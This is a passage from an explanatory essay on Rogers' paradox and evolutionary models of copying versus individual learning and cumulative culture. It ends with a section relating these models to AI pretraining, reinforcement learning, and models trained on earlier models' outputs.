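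It also means that part of the advantage of trying first depends on the strict assumption that a copy-first learner cannot go back to its rejected copy after a failed trial. If it could, it would be at much less of a disadvantage, but to know when to go back it would have to judge which of two wrong behaviours is less wrong. The animals in the simulation can only tell whether a behaviour matches their surroundings.

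The harshness of the environment affects the same term. Try-first does better relative to copy-first when a slightly wrong behaviour still works nearly as well as the right one, and worse when only the exact behaviour works. Rendell and colleagues point out that the model of Enquist and colleagues, in which only one of infinitely many behaviours has any value, is the extreme case that most favours copy-first.

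When animals in a varied environment copied others from anywhere on the grid and settled anywhere on it, almost no rule that included copying spread, because the individual copied had usually lived under different conditions. The exception was try-first, which spread when the environment was very stable and trials reduced fitness only slightly, but it barely raised mean fitness. When there were only ten possible behaviours and trials reduced fitness a lot, copying without testing beat both switching rules. Almost any copied behaviour was reasonably good, and trying to improve on it would have lost more fitness than it gained. Rendell and colleagues suggest that pottery decoration and rug weaving may be like this. A beginner is unlikely to invent a pleasing pattern, but existing patterns are in use because somebody liked them.

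### Acting on clear evidence and copying otherwise

Copy-first and try-first learners judge a behaviour after acquiring it. Boyd and Richerson modelled a learner that instead judges its own evidence about what to do. It acts on that evidence if it is clear and copies otherwise.

The model suits situations in which individuals come across good evidence by luck. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a hunter who happens to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its stability on windy days after a thaw, and so can easily draw an accurate conclusion. Most people never make this observation. An animal that cannot copy has to rely on whatever evidence it gets, while one that can copy is able to disregard weak evidence and copy instead. In the model, each individual inherits a threshold for how good its evidence must be before it trusts its own judgement, and natural selection acts on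 this threshold.

As an invented example, suppose the environment has two possible states and switches between them in 10% of generations. One learner in five sees a sign of the current state that is right 95% of the time, and the other four see a sign that is right 60% of the time. If everyone follows their own sign, 67% are right.

Suppose the learners with weak signs instead copy a random member of the previous generation. At first, that individual was right 67% of the time. The environment may have switched since then, so the copy is right about 64% of the time, which is still more often than a weak sign is. Copying raises the population's average accuracy, which makes the next generation's copies more accurate, and the share of the population that is right settles at 75%.

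The gain depends on who copies. If 80% of the population copied regardless of how good their own evidence was, only 59% would be right, fewer than with no copying. When only people with weak evidence copy, those who still act on their own evidence are right 95% of the time instead of 67%. Unlike in Rogers' model, the payoff of individual learning rises as the threshold for trusting one's own evidence rises. Copiers also benefit, because the new information entering the population they copy is more reliable.

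According to Boyd and colleagues, selection leads to a mix of individual and social learning with higher mean fitness than a population without copying, and to heavy reliance on copying wherever most people find a problem hard to solve alone. They describe this mix as optimal, which is plausible when evidence takes no effort to gather, since a person who follows the more reliable source is more likely to be right and also becomes a better model for others. When gathering evidence does take effort, people are again tempted to let others do it and then copy them.

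### Where is the rabbit?

Kameda and Nakanishi (2003), in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, tested that case with 300 students at Hokkaido University. In each of 60 rounds of a computer game, players had to say which of two nests held a rabbit. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. A correct answer earned 30 yen. Players could consult a "rabbit-search machine", which gave imperfect evidence about the current nest. Players who relied on it alone were right about 67% of the time.

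The experiment had four conditions, because students played either alone or in groups of six, and a search cost 15 yen in half the sessions and was free in the other half. Each student in a group saw for free what three randomly chosen members had answered in the previous round. Nobody learned where the rabbit had been. Every five rounds the players saw their cumulative earnings, and those in groups saw everyone's.

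| | Average earnings (yen) | Correct answers out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, paid search | 877.5 | 36.4 |
| Alone, paid search | 841.4 | 37.2 |
| Groups, free search | 1,263.8 | 42.1 |
| Alone, free search | 1,210.7 | 40.4 |

Players in groups earned about 4% more than players on their own, whether or not searching cost money, and the overall difference was statistically significant. When searches were free, group players earned more because they were right more often. When searches cost money, they were right slightly less often than solo players and earned more only because they spent less. Judging from their earnings, each group member bought about 14 searches, compared with 18 for a solo player.

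The groups also behaved like the foraging flocks described earlier. Over the 60 rounds, the share of members who paid to search fell further than among solo players and varied less and less from group to group, which suggests it was approaching an equilibrium. Players tended to divide into those who searched and those who didn't, rather than each searching some of the time. Kameda and Nakanishi report that their 2002 study with the same game also found this division, but it had no solo players and so could not test Rogers' claim about mean fitness.

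They concluded that the experiment did not support Rogers' claim, but the paid condition is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A player who never bought a search and guessed at random would expect to be right in 30 rounds and earn 900 yen, more than either set of paying players made on average. A search cost 15 yen and raised a solo player's chance of being right from 50% to 67%, which was worth about 5 yen in that round and somewhat more if the player remembered the result. Trial and error is worthwhile in Rogers' model but probably was not for a solo player in this game, so part of the groups' advantage may have been that their members wasted less money. Rogers' argument doesn't apply to the free condition, because nobody has a reason to free-ride when searching is free.

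Kameda and Nakanishi's computer simulations make a better case. Each simulated individual carried three genes. The first determined whether it gave up some fitness to search for evidence about the current environment, and the second set how clear that evidence had to be before the individual would act on it. The third set how strongly it favoured the majority when copying from three members of the previous generation. Kameda and Nakanishi compared this population with one that could search but not copy, running each for 100,000 generations, ten times per setting.

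In the main runs, the evidence was right 66% of the time and the environment changed in 1% of generations. When a search cost 5.4% of the value of the right behaviour, everyone searched in the population without copying, compared with fewer than 5% in the population with copying, which still had higher mean fitness. This advantage held across all the simulated search costs and rates of change. A solo learner always gained from searching in these runs, but would not have gained from the 15-yen searches, which cost half the value of a correct answer.

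Kameda and Nakanishi attributed the gain to what they called cognitive flexibility, the readiness to drop one's own evidence when it is ambiguous. They took the idea from the social psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in the 1950s that people compare themselves with others when physical reality gives them no clear answer. They noted that flexibility could also do harm by exposing those who search to the errors of those who don't, but in the simulations the benefit was larger.

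They also ruled out the majority preference as the cause, because it changes the payoff of copying but not that of individual learners who ignore what others do. The advantage was greatest when the evidence was moderately accurate and vanished when it was perfect, which supports the explanation. With perfect evidence, nobody who searches has any reason to copy, so the population again consists of Rogers' two types.

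### Dividing up the problems

All these learners face one problem at a time. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015) extended Rogers' model to a more complex environment where individuals have limited cognitive resources. They added hybrid learners, which combine copying with trial and error, and found that copying evolves and raises the population's fitness when hybrids can specialise their individual learning.

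A toy case shows why specialising might help. Suppose there are ten separate problems and each individual has the time to solve just one of them by trial and error, always successfully. Each problem's answer becomes outdated in 10% of generations. Without copying, everyone has one right answer out of ten. Now let each individual specialise in one problem, with a tenth of the population on each, and copy the answers to the other nine from random members of the previous generation. The share of individuals with the right answer to a given problem is then

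q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9q

which gives 53%, or more than five right answers each.

Everyone in this population still does as much trial and error as before. The benefit comes from spreading that effort over more problems, not from saving effort, which is the kind of benefit that Rogers showed to disappear. If everyone specialised in the same problem, the other nine would go unsolved and there would be nothing useful to copy. The calculation assumes that each individual has a fixed amount of time for learning and cannot use it for anything else. If individuals could use that time to raise more offspring, some would again do better by copying all ten answers and leaving the solving to others.

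### When telling good from bad has a price

Copy-first and try-first learners need to know whether the behaviour they have just acquired works. Rendell and colleagues assume that an animal can recognise a mismatch with its environment without knowing what the right behaviour would be. Selective learners need to know how far to trust their own evidence. In these models, learners get this knowledge with no loss of fitness.

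Some copied behaviours are quick and easy to test. A person who copies a way of lighting a fire finds out within minutes whether it works. Testing other behaviours is as dangerous as the trial and error that copying is supposed to replace. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat certain marine species. Many of these species contain toxins, and the taboos reduce fish poisoning. A woman who wanted to test a taboo before adopting it would have to eat the forbidden species. The women share the same taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they adopt them by learning selectively from prestigious women.

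People also copy without testing even when testing would be easy. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues review, an adult opens a puzzle box using both necessary and unnecessary steps. Children copy all of them, even steps that a look at the box suggests are pointless, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. Boyd and colleagues think this habit is adaptive where tools and practices are too complex for one person to understand. But people who copy others against their own judgement will also adopt useless or harmful practices, provided these are common and not obviously wrong.

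Suppose each copy-first learner in the earlier example loses k in payoff when it tests its copy, and everything else stays the same. When everyone tests, 82% of copies are good, so a test reveals a bad copy 18% of the time. The trial that follows is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the test is worth 0.18 × 0.3, or about 0.055, to the learner. If k is larger than that, a mutant that copies without testing does better than everyone else.

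Untested copiers then spread, but as they do the average copy gets worse and a test becomes more useful. The population settles where the two types do equally well:

| Cost of a test | Share that copies without testing | Mean fitness | Mean fitness if everyone tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.05 | none | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| 0.15 | 78% | 1.50 | 1.72 |
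| 0.20 | 89% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 1.30 | 1.62 |

In the last row, nobody tests any more. Once a test lowers a learner's fitness by more than 0.21, copy-first learners cannot persist and the population returns to Rogers' equilibrium, although mean fitness would still be 1.62 if everyone tested. A learner that replaces a bad copy improves what later learners can copy but gets nothing for helping them, so individuals would rather leave testing to others, as the snerdwumps did with trial and error.

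An easier test, even a rough one, can therefore help a lot. One option is to judge the people one copies. Boyd and colleagues note that someone who imitates successful people can pick up useful behaviour without understanding why it works, provided the behaviour goes along with success often enough. In the textbook example, a glance at the neighbour's health is a check of this kind.

Testing is hardest to sustain when copying is most reliable. If the environment in the example changed in 1% of generations instead of 10%, 98% of copies would be good in a population where everyone tested. A test would almost always confirm what the learner had copied, so everyone would go on testing only if a test reduced the learner's payoff by less than about 0.006.

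## Cumulative culture and learners that improve on what they copied

In the models so far, copying can at best spread an existing behaviour to everyone. Most of these models treat behaviour as either right or wrong, and even those that partly reward behaviour that is nearly right have a best behaviour that nobody can improve on. The copy-first learners in the last example had a mean fitness of 1.87 out of a possible 2, so even perfect learning would have added little.

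Human skills often improve over many generations as each adds to what it learned from the one before. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, and its products include tools that nobody could invent alone. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost such tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered these tools, and their population shrank without them, but they could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately.

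### Why cumulative culture is rare

Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, cite a review with 97 examples of socially learned foraging habits in animals from baboons to fish. An individual could have learned almost all of these habits alone. Outside humans, they found good evidence of cumulative culture only in birdsong and perhaps in chimpanzees.

They attribute the difference to how the learning happens. Suppose an early hominid discovers how to make sharp flakes by striking stones together. Its companions spend time near the same stones, and some discover flaking for themselves. Biologists call this local enhancement. It can keep a habit going in a group, but each learner starts from scratch, so if one finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement dies with it. Improvements last only if the young can learn a new action by watching another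 individual perform it.

Imitation seems to require special mental abilities, which even clever, sociable cebus monkeys appear to lack. Boyd and Richerson assume that these abilities reduce fitness by a fixed amount, and ask when such abilities could evolve. Their imitator is a copy-first learner that can observe one or more members of the previous generation.

Suppose a skill adds 1 to fitness, a trial succeeds 2% of the time, and the environment changes in 1% of generations. Each imitator observes one individual, and copying reduces fitness as much as a trial does. Only 2% of the animals around the first imitator have the skill, so it rarely sees anything worth copying. By Boyd and Richerson's formula, imitation can spread from rarity only if the ability to imitate reduces fitness by less than about 0.02. In a population of imitators, however, the skill builds up until about 67% have it,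 and imitation then survives even if the ability reduces fitness by as much as 0.65. When half of all trials succeed, the two limits are much closer, at about 0.25 and 0.49. The barrier to the spread of imitation is therefore highest for skills that are hard to learn alone, which are also the skills for which imitation is most useful.

In this model, an animal still either has a skill or lacks it. In Boyd and Richerson's other model, behaviour improves by degrees, and each learner moves a small part of the way from its starting point towards the best behaviour. Animals that don't imitate always start from the same inherited behaviour, whereas imitators can start where somebody in the previous generation finished. The first imitators gain little, because the animals they can copy have each made only one such step. Once imitation is common, the steps add up over generations and the gain becomes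 large.

Boyd and Richerson call this obstacle an adaptive valley, because a species would have to get through a stage in which imitation lowers fitness before it could benefit. They suggest that the ability first evolved for another reason. Understanding that others have their own goals and beliefs, for example, may have helped our ancestors predict one another's behaviour, and later made it possible to learn by watching. Simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* show the same starting problem. Even when the simulations began with social learners, individual learners quickly took over while there was little knowledge to copy, and social learning regained the advantage once enough had built up.

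### An axe with any number of improvements

Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, studied what happens to Rogers' paradox and its solutions when behaviour can keep improving. In their model, each solution to a problem has a level of refinement. For example, a plain rock is a level 1 axe, and sharpening it, drilling a hole and fitting a handle each raise its level. Each level builds on the one before and adds 1 to fitness, and there is no highest level. A more refined axe is harder to copy because the copier has more steps to get right.

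A trial-and-error learner gains each further level with probability p and stops at the first failure, so its chance of reaching at least level n is pⁿ. Adding up these chances gives the average level:

p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p) − 1

With p = 0.85 this is 1/0.15 − 1, or about 5.7 levels. About 20% of learners reach level 10, and 4% reach level 20.

A copier picks a random member of the previous generation and tries to reproduce its solution level by level. At each level it has some chance of an error, which ends the copying there. If the environment has changed since the previous generation, all the old solutions are worthless. The chance of reaching level n by copying is therefore

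(chance of no environmental change) × (chance of copying a level correctly)ⁿ × (share of the previous generation with at least level n)

Ehn and Laland illustrate pure copying with p = 0.85, a 99% chance of copying each level correctly and a 1% chance of environmental change. Fitness is measured as the gain over an arbitrary baseline. Trial and error reduces it by 1, and copying reduces it by 0.2. A trial-and-error learner gets 5.67 levels on average and has a fitness of 4.67. A lone copier gets 5.26 levels on average and has a fitness of 5.06, so copiers spread. Copiers stop spreading when they make up a little over half of the population, where both types have a fitness of 4.67, the same as if nobody had copied. If everyone copied, there would eventually be nothing left to copy, and fitness would be −0.2.

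Rogers' result therefore holds even when behaviour can improve without limit, because copiers never add a level themselves.

### Copying first, then improving

To accumulate improvements, learners must try to add something to what they have copied. Boyd and colleagues argue that this is easier than starting afresh. If a bow is already reasonably good, about half of all small random changes will improve it, while a large change will usually make it worse. West Greenland kayaks improved in small steps like these. After firearms arrived, hunters could not pick up and aim a gun before the kayak veered off course. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which failed, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders steadied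 the kayak enough for shooting, and over the next fifty years hunters improved them into the modern keel.

Ehn and Laland's individual refiner copies first and then, whatever level it has reached, tries to add more levels by trial and error. They compared it with the two switching rules, now with a threshold level k for what counts as good enough. A copy-first learner tries for itself only if its copy is below level k. A try-first learner copies only if its own trials leave it below level k, and then copies the levels above the one it has reached.

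The model's equations give the following long-run averages when p is 0.85, copiers get each level right 95% of the time, and the environment changes in 1% of generations:

| Rule that everyone follows | Average level | Share reaching level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 5.7 | 20% |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 5 | 7.7 | 22% |
| Try-first, satisfied at level 5 | 8.5 | 31% |
| Try-first, satisfied at level 14 | 9.9 | 45% |
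| Individual refiner | 14.6 | 66% |

For these settings, Ehn and Laland found that try-first learners did best with a threshold of 14. Try-first still escapes Rogers' paradox here, because its fitness is higher than that of trial and error and rises as more of the population adopts it. But refiners do better. A round of trial and error adds the same number of levels on average whether it comes before or after copying, but copying adds more when it comes first, because more people have the low levels. A try-first learner already has those levels and can only copy the rarer ones above them. Refiners also always use both kinds of learning, while a try-first learner that is satisfied with its own result never copies.

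Copy-first is not stable at any threshold in this setting. A round of trial and error adds 5.67 levels on average, and every level is worth 1, so a round is worth as much at level 50 as at level 0. If one round gives a learner a net gain, every round does. A copy-first learner satisfied at level 5 therefore does worse than one satisfied at level 6, and the same holds at every higher level. Selection raises the threshold without limit, and a copy-first learner that is never satisfied behaves the same as an individual refiner.

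### Settling for good enough

Each further improvement to a tool usually matters less than the last. Adding a handle to an axe helps a lot, but smoothing the handle helps very little. Ehn and Laland represented this by making fitness the natural logarithm of the average level, minus the fitness lost to learning. Testing a copy is then useful again, because it shows whether the copy is poor enough for trial and error to add more fitness than it takes away.

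In their example, copiers get each level right 90% of the time, copying costs 0.5 and a round of trial and error costs 1, with the other settings as before. A learner that has copied k levels can expect to reach k + 5.67 by trying for itself, so it gains

ln(k + 5.67) − ln(k)

For a learner at level 2 this is 1.34, which is more than the cost of 1. At level 5 it is only 0.76. Gain and cost are equal at about 3.3, and Ehn and Laland put the best threshold for an individual at level 3. For the population as a whole, they found that level 6 is best. The equations show how average level and mean fitness depend on the threshold that everyone uses:

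| Rule that everyone follows | Average level | Share that tries for itself | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 5.7 | 100% | 0.73 |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 1 | 2.5 | 13% | 0.31 |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 2 | 4.2 | 24% | 0.69 |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 3 | 5.5 | 35% | 0.86 |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 6 | 8.1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Copy-first, satisfied at level 8 | 9.1 | 74% | 0.97 |
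| Individual refiner | 11.0 | 100% | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 1 or 2, the population does worse than if nobody copied. As more learners settle for barely adequate copies, fewer look for solutions themselves, and the solutions available to copy get worse.

With a threshold of 3, the population does better than with trial and error alone, but only because it uses fewer trials. Its average level is slightly lower, and 25% of its learners reach level 7, compared with 32% of trial-and-error learners. Most learners that successfully copy three levels stop there, and few discover anything better.

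Raising the threshold to 6 would benefit everyone but would require learners at levels 3 to 5 to keep trying. A learner at level 5 would give up 1 for an expected gain of 0.76, and those who later copied the result would get the rest of the benefit. Selection therefore favours learners that stop earlier.

Always trying to improve is no longer the best rule either. Refiners build better axes than anyone else in the table, but many of their trials take more effort than the improvement is worth, so a learner that stops at a sensible level does better than refiners do. Ehn and Laland found that copy-first was the only stable rule for most combinations of settings with logarithmic payoffs. Try-first was stable only where trial and error took very little effort or was very effective compared with copying. Ehn and Laland note that other animals often seem to try for themselves first and copy when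 that fails, and speculate that teaching and language led our ancestors to copy first by making copying more accurate.

### How much builds up, and how much of it is copied

In the example with 95% copying accuracy, a population of refiners averages 5.7 levels right after an environmental change, when nothing useful remains to copy. If the environment then stays the same, the next generations average 9.9, 12.4, 13.8 and 14.4 levels, and the average settles just under 15. Ehn and Laland's benchmark for accumulation is what two rounds of trial and error would produce, which here is 11.3 levels. Refiners pass it in the second generation after a change.

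Try-first learners can copy levels they failed to find themselves, but they never try to improve on what they copied, so in Ehn and Laland's terms they don't accumulate culture over generations. Copy-first learners accumulate culture only when what they copied doesn't satisfy them.

The average levels off once each generation loses as many levels to copying errors as it adds by trial and error. A copier with a 5% chance of error at each level can copy only 19 levels on average, even from somebody with a thousand. Small differences in accuracy have large effects. All else equal, refiners average about 11 levels if they copy each level correctly 90% of the time, 15 at 95% and 30 at 99%. Lewis and Laland (2012) argue in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* that accuracy is the central explanation for accumulation.

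The accuracy of copying also affects how much of a population's behaviour is socially transmitted, or acquired from others. Ehn and Laland computed this share over a wide range of settings, with a 10% chance of environmental change and, for the switching rules, a threshold of 5. The share never exceeded 70% for try-first learners and peaked at about 90% for copy-first learners. For refiners it came close to 100% when copying was accurate and trials rarely succeeded. In most settings, however, less than half of behaviour was socially transmitted under any rule. The share exceeded half only where copying was much more effective than trial and error.

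Ehn and Laland also assumed that learning is equally demanding however much there is to learn. Mesoudi (2011) argues in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that complex knowledge takes longer to acquire, so a population may reach a point where mastering what is already known leaves no time to add to it. In his simulations, accumulation stops at this limit. As evidence that learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates, he notes that British students taking a master's degree in mathematics learn almost nothing discovered after about 1900. He also cites an analysis of Nobel laureates and inventors, which found that they were most likely to make a major contribution at about age 32 in 1900 and about 38 in 2000, because training took longer.

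### When learning takes time away from reproduction

Whether selection favours learning rules that accumulate culture depends heavily on how much learning reduces fitness. *Evolutionarily stable learning schedules and cumulative culture in discrete generation models* (Aoki, Wakano and Lehmann, 2012) models animals that learn in two stages, neither of which reduces fitness. Copying first and then learning by trial and error was evolutionarily stable under many conditions, and wherever it was stable it was also best for the population.

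Wakano and Miura (2014), in *Trade-off between learning and exploitation*, found that the result changes if time spent learning reduces the time left for reproducing. Kobayashi, Wakano and Ohtsuki, in *A paradox of cumulative culture*, analysed a simplified version in a constant environment. In this version, each individual copies knowledge, improves it, then uses it to reproduce. An individual's fitness is its knowledge multiplied by the fraction of its life left for reproduction.

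Suppose a beginner starts absorbing a teacher's knowledge at a rate that would cover all of it in a tenth of a lifetime, then slows down as less remains. The population does best if everyone spends 80% of life copying, 10% improving and 10% reproducing. Knowledge then grows to about 300 times what one person could discover in a lifetime of solitary trials. But someone who moved half their copying time to reproduction would still absorb 98% of that knowledge and would have five times as long to reproduce. People who do this spread through the population until they replace the others, and knowledge declines.

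If everyone copies random adults, the stable schedule is about 20% copying, 10% improving and 70% reproducing. People then know less than they could have discovered alone in a lifetime. They spend as much time improving as before, but they learn so much less thoroughly that each generation loses much of what the previous one knew.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether learning only from one's parents would solve this problem, since the benefits of careful learning would then go to the learner's own children. This worked in an infinitely large population, but even a little copying from other adults greatly reduced the knowledge that accumulated. In finite populations, culture hardly accumulated at all, because family lines died out by chance before they had built up much knowledge. Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *From information free-riding to information sharing*, treat such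 free-riding as a cooperative dilemma central to cumulative culture and ask how humans have solved it.

In a tournament of computer programs, successful entries also often left improvement to others. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, invited entries that specified when to learn something new and when to refine something already known. Refined behaviour brought higher payoffs, but entries did not generally benefit from refining it themselves. While behaviour was still improving, the most successful entries refined only under certain conditions. Once it was highly refined, entries that simply copied did well.

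### Discarding harmful traits

In all these models, the traits that accumulate are either useful or, like an outdated axe in Ehn and Laland's model, worthless but harmless. Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Evolution of imitation does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture*, tracked many cultural traits at once and found that harmful traits accumulate along with useful ones, so genetic evolution favoured only limited social learning. Culture could raise fitness, and more refined social learning could evolve, if individuals could identify and discard harmful traits, which Enquist and Ghirlanda call adaptive filtering.

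Suppose, hypothetically, that each generation adds five useful practices and five harmful ones to those it has copied, and that a tenth of all practices disappear at each handover. In the long run people have 50 of each, and if a harmful practice does as much damage as a useful one does good, culture has no net benefit. More accurate copying would not help, because it would preserve both kinds equally. But if learners also discard 30% of the harmful practices they copy, the harmful ones settle at about 13 or 14 while the useful ones remain at 50. Learners don't have to be very good at spotting harmful practices, because each generation gets another chance to discard what the last one missed.

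How well people can filter out poor solutions depends on how clearly they see results. In online programming contests, every entry has an explicit score, and *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that entrants mostly copied the most successful entry. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that copying based on payoff removes poor solutions when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but that improvement is slower when payoffs are noisy or delayed.

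A learner may also see that someone is successful without knowing which of their habits is responsible. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, an uncle's bow shoots farther because of how he attaches the sinew, but the learner copies the bow's thickness and taper as well. The extra copying is harmless in this case. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the same tendency to imitate people with prestige may explain why some people risk their lives to climb icy peaks.

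## What the model's quantities correspond to in AI training

The learners in these models are animals and people, but since 2023 several researchers have applied the theory to AI. Some of its quantities have close counterparts in AI training, and others have only loose ones.

### Published versions of the comparison

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, contrast language models, which learn mainly by imitating what people have produced, with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days. No person can gather that much experience, so people rely heavily on solutions they inherit from others. A machine that learns by trial and error at this scale depends less on inherited solutions.

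Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) applied Rogers' model directly in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. They treat language models as having "socially learned" from nearly everything people have written on the web. Their examples of individual learning by an AI system are self-play, checking code against a compiler, searching the web and acting in the physical world. They added an AI system to a simulated population and found that Rogers' result still held when people could copy the system without a penalty.

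*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) uses this framework and adds more AI systems to the population. The result is almost the same unless something directs each learner to the right source. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) uses Rogers' theory to explain what happens when models train on text from earlier models.

*LLM Language Learning as Evolution* proposes dropping the idea of learning altogether and treating training as a very fast form of evolution. Le also suggests a version of this, in which pretraining is a slow layer, like genetic evolution, and later training is a faster layer on top. The comparison fits the timing, since one long pretraining run serves many shorter rounds of later training. It fits the source of the information less well, because evolution keeps what survives in the environment, whereas pretraining keeps what people wrote,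 whether or not it was true. The source is what matters for Rogers' argument, and in that respect pretraining is closer to copying.

Another objection is that a model may not be a learner in the relevant sense. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a cultural technology, closer to the printing press or a market than to an intelligent agent. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) similarly treats them as a way to access what other people have written. On this view, the copiers are the people who use the model. Both views can be useful, because developers have to decide how a model should learn and users have to decide whether to rely on it.

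### The quantities one by one

| In Rogers' model | In AI training | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations | Good, though a model learns from millions of writers and developers select the text |
| Trial and error | Reinforcement learning | Fair, because people write the tasks and the rewards |
| Cost of a trial (c) | Computing, time and risk | Fair, but the cost depends on what the model has already copied |
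| Rate of change (u) | Outdated training data and new tasks | Good for outdated facts, weaker for new tasks |
| Fitness | Measured performance | Poor, because test scores leave out the cost of learning |

**Copying.** A snerdwump copies one individual, while an AI model learns from everyone in its training data. If the model gives each answer as often as the data do, as Le assumes, it is right exactly as often as a copier who picks one writer at random. For example, if 950 web pages name a town's former mayor and 50 name the new one, the model names the new mayor 5% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer does worse, because it doesn't name the new mayor until the newer pages outnumber the older ones.

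Copiers in Rogers' model do not choose whom to copy, so they cannot favor good sources. In AI training, developers make that choice by filtering the data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) points out that this filtering happens entirely outside the AI model, which therefore cannot weight sources by reliability as it learns.

**Trial and error.** *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has traditionally studied agents that learn alone from their own experience. Language models learn only partly in this way, because people write the tasks and scoring rules and often supply the correct answers. Brinkmann and colleagues compare a model rewarded according to human preferences to a student who produces many solutions, and the people to teachers who select the best. In Go, by contrast, people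 supply only the rules, which determine the winner.

In Rogers' model, the **cost of a trial** is a fixed fraction of the benefit of behaving correctly. In AI training, it includes the computing needed to generate and score answers, the time this takes, and any damage a wrong action causes. A developer can put a price on the computing, but damage is harder to price and may affect someone else, for example if an agent deletes a customer's files while trying out a command.

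Le counts one model release as a generation, so the rate of change, u, is the chance that a fact changes between releases. It depends partly on how often the developer releases models. A fact that changes about once in ten years has a u of roughly 10% if new models come out yearly and 2.5% if they come out every three months.

Le tested the effect of such changes on a small language model with 125 million weights. The training text described 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. In each of ten generations, Le trained a new model on a mixture of 30% fresh text, which gave people's current cities, and 70% text generated by the previous model. When nobody moved, the later models named the correct city for 19% of the people. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, this fell to 12%, and for another 8% the models named a city where the person used to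 live.

In those runs, every generation started from the same pretrained weights. When each generation instead continued from its predecessor's weights, the models had learned more but also retained more outdated facts. They named the correct city for 65% of people when nobody moved and for 28% when people moved often. With frequent moves, the models named a former city for 21% of people. Models trained only on fresh text were right about 53% of the time, however often people moved.

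Le also tried a milder kind of change, in which the text's topics and vocabulary shifted but little of the old text became false. This barely affected how many of the rare words then in use appeared in the training text. Rogers' u therefore corresponds most closely to facts that stop being true. A new task differs because it has no old answer that could become wrong. In the model, it is like setting u to 1 for that task, since copying does no better than guessing.

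**Fitness.** A benchmark score measures how often a model is right but, unlike mean fitness, doesn't account for the resources used in learning. In the worked example of Rogers' model, the share of animals with the right behaviour fell from 100% to 78% as copying spread, while mean fitness ended where it began. A benchmark would have shown only the drop in accuracy. A developer who looks only at scores will therefore tend to use more trial and error than is worthwhile.

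### One developer and many

When a snerdwump fails to check the environment, most of the harm falls on others. A developer training one model, however, both pays for the trials and benefits when that model, and later models trained on its outputs, reuse what the trials found. The developer can therefore choose the best mix of imitation and reinforcement learning, as a planner would, and nothing pushes it towards the equilibrium mix. It may still choose badly, but Rogers' argument gives no reason to expect this.

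The equilibrium matters when many parties each decide whether to copy or pay for trials. In an invented example with ten AI companies, each company can spend 40 per product cycle on its own reinforcement learning and get a model worth 100, for a net gain of 60. Or it can train for free on the outputs of another company's new model and get a model worth 80. If no company pays for trials, there is nothing new to copy and every company gets zero.

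Suppose the companies decide independently and all have the same chance of copying. Copying and paying for trials give the same average gain when that chance is about 86%. There is then a 75% chance that at least one of the other nine has paid, so a company that copies gains 75% of 80, or 60, on average. Every company therefore averages 60, the same as if copying were impossible. In about one cycle in five, nobody pays for trials. A planner in charge of all ten would have one company pay and nine copy, for an average gain of 78.

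Real companies can observe one another, and some lead in every cycle, so the followers may end up better off than the leader. Leaders can also make copying harder by restricting access to their models, or charge for that access. Rogers' result depends on everyone being able to lead or follow on equal terms, which may not be true in an industry with a few rich companies.

The same problem arises when people can either ask an AI or find something out for themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study how AI changes people's incentives to learn. In Le's mathematical model, what people write becomes training data for the next AI, and the AI's accuracy settles at 1 − c, where c is the share of the benefit that finding out uses up. If that share is 30%, the AI ends up right 70% of the time and people are no better off than before it existed.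 Le shows that people gain on average if learning is harder for some than for others, or if answers are easy to check, but has not tested these results on real users.

### A prior makes trials succeed

A second difference from Rogers' model, which may matter more, is that copying changes what trial and error can achieve in a language model, because the model's attempts come from the distribution it learned in pretraining. In Rogers' model, trial and error lowers a snerdwump's fitness by the same amount whatever its companions know.

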